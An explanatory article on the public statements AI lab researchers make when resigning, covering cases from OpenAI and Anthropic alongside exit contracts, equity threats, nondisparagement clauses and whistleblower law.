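# What to say in public when leaving an AI lab: praise, silence or criticism

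## What people write when they leave, with two examples from OpenAI in May 2024

A departure post is a public statement, usually on X, a blog or a forum, in which someone announces that they are leaving an employer. Many come from staff of the frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. A gracious post thanks or praises the employer and contains no criticism. A vague post gives no reason for leaving, or none specific enough to check. A candid post criticizes the employer or the industry, whatever its tone. The labels can overlap, since a post that praises everyone and explains nothing is both gracious and vague.

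Two posts by Anthropic staff in 2026 show how much departure statements can differ. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's Safeguards Research team, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) reported that Sharma referred to Anthropic only vaguely and did not explain the decision to leave. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger and raced anyway.

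### Who reads these posts, and why

When departing writers address readers directly, they most often address former colleagues. Coxon urged lab researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like and to consider calling for different conditions. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, two current Anthropic employees responded by publicly backing parts of the post. One of them, the alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, agreed that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as intended.

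Journalists and lawmakers read departure posts too. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Members of Congress from both parties called for new AI rules that same week, and Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier statements by lab staff. Most departure posts reach far fewer people.

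Future employers also read departure posts, though less visibly. Researchers often move between rival labs, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a source who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. A lab with that worry has an obvious reason to look at how a candidate left their last job, but there is little evidence on how much weight recruiters give to a post.

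Apart from the colleagues, none of these readers can see inside the labs. In June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, described this problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the risks are, with only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They argued that until governments oversee the labs effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account. The signatories were campaigning for more freedom to speak, so they had an interest in stressing how much outsiders depend on insiders. But six of the thirteen signed anonymously, which fits their complaint that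 speaking openly carries risks.

Contracts limit what a leaver can write, and equity (shares or similar units in the company) often gives the limits their force. The following terms matter for everything that comes after:

- A **confidentiality agreement** forbids revealing internal information. Employees usually sign it on joining, and it still binds them after they leave.
- A **nondisparagement clause** forbids criticising the employer, even on the basis of public information.
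- A **general release** is a document in which a leaver waives legal claims against the company. OpenAI's also contained a nondisparagement clause, and in May 2024 leavers who refused to sign risked their equity.
- **Vested equity** is equity that the employee has already earned. A leaver loses whatever is still unvested: Coxon quit two months before any had vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).
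- A **tender offer** is an organised sale in which holders of a private company's equity can turn it into cash.

### Sutskever's post

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

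Sutskever's position had been awkward since November 2023, when, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the decision, and Altman returned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that Sutskever never went back to work at the company.

Sutskever's post of 14 May mentions none of this. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) "that is both safe and beneficial". He said he trusted the leadership of Altman, the president Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer Mira Murati and his own successor, Jakub Pachocki, to do it. He also said he would miss everyone. On why he was leaving, he mentioned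 only a new project that meant a lot to him personally, and said he would share details later. Fortune (2024) took the statement as a sign that he was not leaving over safety. Altman was at least as warm in his reply, which OpenAI (2024) published the same day. He called Sutskever "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation" and a dear friend.

Sutskever later testified under oath about some of what the post left out. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". He had earlier told lawyers that the resulting document was 52 pages long. He also disclosed an OpenAI stake worth about $7 billion by May 2026.

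The testimony doesn't show that the post was insincere. It concerns what Sutskever thought before the vote of November 2023, and he later voted to bring Altman back, so he may have changed his mind by the following May. His stated reason for leaving also holds up reasonably well. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* describes an October 2025 deposition in which he said he left because he had "a big new vision". Readers in 2024 could learn from the post that a new project was coming, but not that he had compiled a long case against Altman, the first leader he listed.

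### Leike's thread

Leike's first post, that same week, said only "I resigned." On Friday 17 May he explained his resignation in a thread on X. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a log of the week's events on a web forum, reproduces the thread's central passages.

He wrote the day after his last day as head of alignment, and began with what his team had done in about three years. It had launched InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, and had started research on having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones. "I love my team," he wrote. He also thanked people outside it and called OpenAI's staff smart, kind and effective. He said leaving was one of the hardest things he had ever done, because controlling AI smarter than people was an urgent problem and he had joined OpenAI thinking it was the best place in the world to work on it.

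He then explained that he was leaving because he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities", and the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, robustness against attack and effects on society. He was concerned that OpenAI was not on course to get these right.

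His next complaint was concrete enough for reporters to check. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had at times struggled for compute, the processing power that AI research runs on. Half a dozen people familiar with the team supported this account, telling Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Five said the trouble grew worse after the board fight of November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start. One source also said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20%, so it might have meant a fifth of the total every year or only 5% a year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but later reporting supports their account. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, gives the team's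 actual share as around 1% to 2%.

The researcher reminded readers that building machines smarter than humans is inherently dangerous, then wrote what became the most widely quoted sentence, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) opened their news report, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, with it. The criticism is a judgement about a whole company over several years, and is much harder for an outsider to test than the claim about compute.

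Leike closed by addressing the employees who were staying. He wrote that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company" and that they should act with the gravity appropriate to what they were building. He said he believed they could bring about the cultural change and that he was counting on them. The thread ended with a heart emoji for OpenAI.

Leike's omissions look as deliberate as what he included. He named no executive, referring only to "OpenAI leadership". He disclosed no document and gave no figure for the compute his team had asked for or received. He did not mention the 20% pledge, although it was public, or name any product, although OpenAI had released GPT-4o four days earlier. Readers learned what he thought had gone wrong, but not who had made the decisions. Kahn's sources supplied names four days later.

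OpenAI's leaders replied publicly and politely. Altman wrote that he was very appreciative of Leike's work and sad to see him go, and added, "He's right we have a lot more to do". Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* reports that he also promised a longer post. He and Brockman published it on Saturday 18 May, and Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) presented it as a direct response to the criticism.

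Altman and Brockman thanked Leike again. They said OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities and had laid the foundations for releasing systems safely, citing GPT-4 as an example. They also said that the future would be harder than the past, so OpenAI's safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and they accepted that this might delay releases. They did not dispute anything specific that Leike had written, and they did not mention compute or the end of the Superalignment team. In the forum log, their note was dismissed as saying nothing much. That is a little harsh given the remark about delays, but the note did not address the one complaint that outsiders could check.

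### Warmth and information

It is more useful to rate a departure post on two separate things, warmth and information, than on a single scale from gracious to candid. Warmth is the thanks, praise or affection it contains for people. Information is what a reader can learn from it about the reasons for leaving, in terms definite enough to check or to argue with. People tend to use the single scale, as if each kind word took the place of a criticism, but Leike's thread was at least as affectionate as Sutskever's post and also explained his reasons at length.

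Research on ordinary resignations supports keeping the two apart. Anthony Klotz and Mark Bolino surveyed 53 students and 423 other people about how they had quit a job, and sorted the answers into seven styles. The Psychologist reports that 31% had resigned "by the book", giving proper notice and being open about the reason, and 29% in a "perfunctory" way. *Is breaking up hard to do?*, which sets out the same seven styles, describes a perfunctory resignation as similar to a by-the-book one but terser and with no reason given. A "grateful goodbye" typically includes thanks to the employer. Managers noticed the missing reason even when nobody had been rude. SHRM's *7 Ways People Quit Their Jobs* lists the perfunctory style among those managers see as negative, though not necessarily harmful. Most of these resignations were conversations with a boss, so the findings cannot show how managers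 at a lab would feel about reading the reason on X.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024, used the combination missing from the two posts above when he spoke to the news site Vox that same week in May.

| Warmth | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | "It was an honor and a privilege to have worked together" (Sutskever) |
| High | High | "I loved this team, and I am leaving because management kept refusing us the compute we needed." (invented) |
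| Low | High | "I gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" (Kokotajlo) |
| Low | Low | "I resigned." (Leike's first post) |

The ratings apply to each sentence on its own. A sombre tone should not count as information. Sharma's warning of a world in peril was far more alarming than anything in Leike's thread, but Leike gave readers much more information about why he had left.

Confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements can also limit how people explain their departure, though people can still thank their colleagues. A confidentiality agreement can keep details out of a post, and a nondisparagement clause can keep out the reasons for leaving when those reasons amount to criticism.

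## Before resigning: checking the contract and the equity

Anyone who wants a free choice about what to post should read the paperwork before giving notice, because exit papers can arrive with a deadline of only a few days. The checks start with what the employee has already signed:

1. Collect everything signed on joining, including the confidentiality agreement and the rules that govern the equity.
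2. Ask for the exit papers early, and see what the company gives in return for a signature. Severance pay is new money, but vested equity already belongs to the leaver.
3. Find out what happens to vested equity if the leaver refuses to sign. The answer may be in the equity plan and not in the employment contract.
4. Find out whether a former employee can sell the equity, when, and who decides.
5. Note the deadline. California employers must allow at least five business days for consulting a lawyer about a separation agreement. Under US federal law, workers aged 40 or over get at least 21 days to consider waiving age-discrimination claims.
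6. See an employment lawyer before signing anything. If the equity is a large part of the household's wealth, or the planned post draws on internal information, it is better to go before resigning.

### OpenAI's papers before May 2024

OpenAI's old exit terms are the best documented, because Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, obtained hundreds of pages of company documents in May 2024. Former employees have described other terms.

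Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company's sign-on agreements had threatened staff with the loss of vested equity if it fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. His statement, reproduced in Zvi's June 2024 newsletter post *OpenAI #8*, also credits OpenAI with having recently withdrawn the term. Under a term like that, posting while still employed is riskier than posting after leaving.

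Departing staff had to sign the general release, whose nondisparagement clause had no end date. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that the terms barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. People who had signed could still publish a gracious post, but they could not tell readers that they had agreed not to criticise the company.

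Leavers had 60 days to sign the release if they wanted to keep their vested units (OpenAI's form of equity at the time), and most signed. But in two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

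One departing employee who refused to sign and went to a lawyer received new papers with a different threat. Anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other share sales that the company arranged.

That threat could do nearly as much damage as cancellation. An employee of a listed company such as Google can sell vested shares on the stock market whatever the employer thinks of them. OpenAI was private, so its staff generally had to wait for a tender offer, and its documents gave the company absolute discretion over who took part. Someone shut out of every tender offer would still own the units, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had cancelled nothing. But they could not turn the units into cash, and would bear the whole risk of a fall in value while waiting for a stock market listing that might never come.

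OpenAI also had less drastic powers over former employees' equity. CNBC, quoted by Zvi, reported that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. The company could also buy back a former employee's equity at "fair market value" whenever it chose. This alarmed some former staff, because they had declared a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities when they received their units. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

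Being unable to sell shares can hurt even when nobody intends it as a punishment. In *'I'm just stuck'*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in vested shares. Ho could not sell them until OpenAI had listed on the stock market and the lockup (the period after a listing when insiders may not sell) had ended. He thought a 50% fall in the company's value was plausible, and advised former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could.

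### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He hoped the company would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman seemed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. In his parting email to his team he wrote, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald.

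OpenAI then asked him to sign the general release. In a public statement on 4 June, he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. He and his wife concluded that "my freedom to speak up in the future" mattered more than the money. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. The company accepted this, and they parted ways.

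Kokotajlo had given a less polished explanation in May, in a forum thread that simeon_c started to ask whether funders could repay some of what Kokotajlo had lost. He wrote that he had basically wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company later. He did not yet know what he would want to say, was a little scared of media attention, and was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Giving up money to keep that option open is a more realistic model for most leavers than resigning with an exposé already written.

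In the same thread he estimated that the equity would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He clarified to another user that this total included the equity, so the family would keep the remaining 15% or less. He later told the New York Times that the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, which at 85% would leave the family with about $300,000. TIME put the equity at about $2 million.

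After refusing, he could publish his opinion of OpenAI but not internal facts about the company. He wrote that he had signed something on joining and was "still under confidentiality obligations", but had taken on no new ones when he left.

Kokotajlo kept his equity. Piper's first article reported that he had had to surrender it, and people still repeat that version. But on 22 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, and Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he still had his. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented him without charge, nevertheless wrote of the equity's "restoration", according to Zvi's summary. The two accounts can be reconciled. Kokotajlo resigned in April, so his 60 days had probably not run out when OpenAI changed its position. He made the decision expecting to lose the money, and the company withdrew the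 threat before carrying it out. His outcome doesn't show that refusing was safe, because OpenAI backed down only after the press had published its terms.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner from the Superalignment team that spring, shortly before equity worth close to $1 million was due to vest. He says the company offered him that equity if he signed the exit papers, and that he refused. A clause that silences a critic is just as restrictive when the company pays for it, but the offer he describes was a more ordinary bargain because the equity was not already his.

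### The apology and the withdrawal

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. She asked OpenAI whether it was, and a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised the next day, 18 May. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that the exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling it. He called it one of the few times he had been embarrassed running OpenAI, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

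Four days later Vox published documents that made the apology harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule plainly. The same rule, along with the powers over tender offers, was in the incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed those on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. He had therefore formally approved the powers behind the threat, although this does not prove he knew how staff were using the provision, since chief executives sign many documents without studying them. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction.

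The same day, OpenAI announced that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the departing employee. Such clauses are more common when senior people negotiate their own terms. Piper later wrote that the exception covered Sutskever.

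Some of the release emails said that OpenAI was releasing the recipient from the clause, while others said only that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to run the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out that the original agreement required both sides to sign any change, so the legal force of an email was unclear. The email to Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, freed him to criticise the company but not to mention that the agreement had existed, so he asked human resources for permission to mention it. Anyone relying on such a release should get it in a signed document that also covers the secrecy term.

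Vox noted at the time that OpenAI had not promised to let former staff take part in tender offers regardless of what they signed or said. The company said only that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. CNBC reported later in June 2024 that OpenAI had agreed to give current and former employees the same sales limit.

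### Exit terms in late 2026

OpenAI has not publicly gone back on its promise to drop nondisparagement clauses, and the behaviour of two leavers in 2026 is consistent with that promise. Ho called the frontier labs overvalued within a day of announcing his departure, while still holding his shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic while still owning OpenAI equity. Neither case shows what the current exit papers contain. OpenAI also restructured as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so the equity rules Vox published may no longer apply to someone leaving today.

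Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relays a report that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped requiring staff to work for six months before any equity vests. The company had cut the wait from 12 months to six that April, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar change in the summer. People who leave OpenAI after a few months can now take some equity with them, unlike Coxon, who lost his unvested Anthropic equity by quitting at four months. They therefore also have vested equity to worry about when they leave.

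Anthropic used nondisparagement clauses too. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since June, and would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns. Signatories were also free to disclose that they had signed. That October the company added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. The policy still allowed nondisparagement clauses, provided they did not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. That promise does not cover criticism of Anthropic on other subjects, such as pay or a manager's conduct, so a leaver who accepts severance has reason to read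 the wording closely.

Less is public about the other labs. Google and Meta are listed companies, so they cannot control sales of vested shares through tender offers. Google DeepMind has reportedly used noncompete terms of up to a year for some staff in Britain, which delay the next job but do not limit criticism. In March 2025 Meta used a nondisparagement clause in a 2017 severance agreement to persuade an arbitrator to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, from promoting a critical memoir. She did not work in AI research, but a Meta researcher offered severance should look for the same clause. Apart from the vesting change, little is known about xAI's terms.

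### What the law protects

Most of the relevant American law protects people who report a problem to an authority or a manager, and very little of it protects people who post about the problem on X.

| Law | What it covers | Does it protect a public post? |
|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act | Non-supervisory staff acting together over pay and working conditions | Sometimes, if the post concerns working conditions |
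| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 | Anyone reporting a possible breach of securities law | No, only communication with the SEC |
| California's Silenced No More Act | Disclosures about harassment, discrimination and other unlawful acts at work | Yes, but only about those acts |
| California's SB 53 | Staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier AI developers | No, only reports to authorities, managers or colleagues with power to act |
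| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Workers reporting AI security flaws, dangers or legal violations | No, only reports to federal authorities, Congress or the employer |

The National Labor Relations Act comes closest to protecting an ordinary candid post. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement whose broad nondisparagement and confidentiality terms would waive employees' rights under the Act. But the ruling does not cover supervisors, which probably excludes people in jobs like Leike's, and a post about AI's danger to the public may have too little to do with working conditions to be protected. The ruling is also vulnerable to political change, since the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the official guidance on it in February 2025.

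The SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting to the Commission. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements did this.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first of these laws written for frontier labs. It bars the labs from using contracts to stop covered staff from disclosing a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Staff can report either to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 covers employees, so someone about to leave should ask a lawyer whether it protects reports made after their last day. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection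 Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend similar protection nationwide and stop employers from making workers sign it away.

British law goes a little further, which matters to Google DeepMind's staff in London. It can protect a worker who tells the press or public about a danger to health or safety, but the conditions are strict. In most cases the worker must have raised the matter elsewhere first or have a good reason for not doing so.

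### Confidentiality after nondisparagement clauses

Barnes ranked confidentiality agreements among the biggest restraints on criticism of the labs, because they cover anything a person observed on the inside. She thought nondisparagement clauses had never been the main restraint, since they make a difference only when the criticism rests on public information. She also mentioned the labs' informal power over research partners and over friends who still work there, and many researchers' wish to remain neutral experts.

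*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of June 2024 that Kokotajlo helped to organise, was largely about this remaining restraint. Its signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection falls short because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked the labs to make four commitments, including to stop prohibiting criticism about risk or punishing it through vested equity, to provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture in which staff could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

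The fourth was the contentious one. The signatories wanted labs not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first, but they wanted people to be free to go to the public until then.

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected that this would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that some secrets from a frontier lab are dangerous in themselves. He also feared it would damage an informal bargain in which labs let employees voice worries about AI in public as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. He thought this bargain had served the field well. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that in her experience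 colleagues asked for her ethical concerns about launches, knowing she might delay one. Zvi supported the first three demands but thought the fourth went too far.

Achiam overlooked the demand's conditions when he called it "carte blanche". But he had found a weakness in the letter, which did not settle who would decide whether a channel was adequate. SB 53 has since given some safety staff at the largest labs an anonymous internal channel and a protected route to the authorities, but not the right to publish confidential information.

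If no nondisparagement clause binds them, departing employees can criticise a lab's public decisions, give their opinion of its leadership, and explain in general terms why they lost confidence in the lab. Publishing internal figures, documents or details of unreleased models is likely to breach a confidentiality agreement, however serious the concern. Someone whose concern depends on that kind of evidence should take it to a lawyer, and possibly to a regulator, before writing a public post that omits it.

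## Deciding how much to say: what each choice costs and achieves

Within the limits of their contracts, people leaving a lab have six main options, which they can combine over time. For example, William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 without giving a public reason and criticised the company before a Senate subcommittee seven months later.

| Option | Best case for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
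| Praise the employer | It keeps friendships and references, and the praise may simply be true | Later criticism can look inconsistent |
| Give no reason | The leaver commits to nothing while working out what they think | Other people supply a reason |
| Criticise the whole industry | It suits a problem that no single lab can fix | No particular company has to answer |
| Criticise the employer specifically | Reporters and regulators have something to check | It carries the highest legal and personal risk |
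| Leave quietly and speak later | There is time to take advice and choose an audience | Inside knowledge goes out of date |
| Speak while still employed | The speaker keeps their access and colleagues can act on the criticism | The employer can fire the speaker |

Praise deserves more credit than critics of the labs give it, since plenty of people leave with no serious complaint. It can also be informative. When OpenAI co-founder John Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, a specific claim that others could dispute. But a gracious post gives the leaver no control over what the employer says next. In February 2026, two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted friendly farewells on X. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Elon Musk then made it sound as if he had pushed them out.

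### Sharma's letter and Hitzig's essay

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic that same week with a two-page, footnoted letter. He wrote about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes the passage where he came closest to criticising Anthropic. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions", and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not say which values he meant or where the pressure came from.

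Sharma may have had no single grievance to report, and nobody owes the public one. But other people can use a vague post as evidence for a theory its writer never put forward. Two weeks after his post, *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety* (Kara, 2026) presented his departure as a sign that governments and their defence demands were overriding safeguards at AI companies. The passages that the press quoted contain nothing about defence.

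Two days after Sharma's letter, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay. She objected to the advertising that OpenAI had just begun to roll out in ChatGPT. She argued that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", and compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected those promises to erode because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

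Hitzig needed no confidential information to make this argument. The ads and OpenAI's promises were public, and in a few years anyone will be able to check whether OpenAI kept those promises. Among the 2026 departures, her essay is the best model for someone with a specific objection and a confidentiality agreement. But it is a limited model, because she was predicting misconduct, not reporting it, and many of the worries that lead people to leave frontier labs are harder to connect to a public product decision.

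### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his equity had vested.

Coxon gave the story to the Wall Street Journal before he posted anything. In the article, which To Vima republished, he said he had chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety and had found its efforts earnest. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

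His seven-post thread followed on the evening of 8 September. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and expressed fear in private. He attributed Anthropic's part in the race to a belief that nobody else would act responsibly.

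Although Coxon named two employers, most of his criticism was about the industry. He disclosed no documents and described no incidents. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon the same night. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan reported that Marks attributed continued AI development to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

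Their support is good evidence that people at Anthropic hold these beliefs and feel caught in a race. It does not show that the beliefs are correct, since 10% is a personal estimate and nobody can measure the true figure. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman report in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Hubinger qualified his statement in a follow-up, adding that Anthropic's own risk report gives current AI little chance of gaining such power. Anthropic referred CNN to that follow-up when the reporters asked for comment.

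Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded within the week with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on Saturday 12 September, which called for AI companies to slow down. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) reported that Coxon welcomed it on television the next day as "a substantial step". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, reported that Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blogger compared the two men's texts and found that they agreed on the danger but not on the remedy. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

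Politicians reacted even faster. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

### Objections to Coxon's thread

Critics questioned how much Coxon could know about Anthropic after such a short stay. Some put it at six weeks, and paddo cites a report that Coxon joined only in July, which conflicts with Coxon's own account of four months. He also worked on training models rather than on safety. A short stay would badly weaken a claim about how Anthropic makes decisions, but it matters less for his claim about what AI researchers believe, because he had spent three years among them at two labs and more senior people confirmed what he said.

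A more serious complaint is that Coxon offered no evidence of wrongdoing. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or specific cases in which leaders had ignored warning signs. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public.

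Publishing internal emails would probably have breached Coxon's confidentiality agreements, so part of this demand is unreasonable. But Hitzig had made a specific case from public facts, and Coxon could have done the same with the hacking incidents both labs had already acknowledged. Forlini also saw a possible advantage in Coxon's lack of detail, since other researchers might find it easier to speak up if nobody expected them to prove a case.

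She also faulted him for not telling the public what to do. His proposals included the temporary ban, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* highlighted, and he urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions". But he gave readers who worked outside AI no instructions, and other people on social media suggested calling legislators.

Some people also suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon answered that he had nothing left to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but he still held OpenAI equity, which could rise if investors became more excited about AI in general. However, a call to ban capability improvements would be an odd way to promote either company.

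Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Coxon was sincere but objected to the effect of the post. He argued that the story spread because fear attracts attention, and that it had pushed opinion among AI researchers towards the extremes. He expected people who favour rapid development to dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers". Lambert considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks deserve serious debate. If he is right, a post about extinction can make people less willing to listen to warnings about smaller, more likely dangers. The early political reaction gave his forecast little support.

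### Why the thread spread so far

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the audiences for three public statements. Jan Leike's thread of May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, Sharma's letter drew about 1 million in 48 hours, and Coxon's thread passed 100 million within days. By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. The figures are for views rather than people and cover different periods, but adjusting for this would not close the gap.

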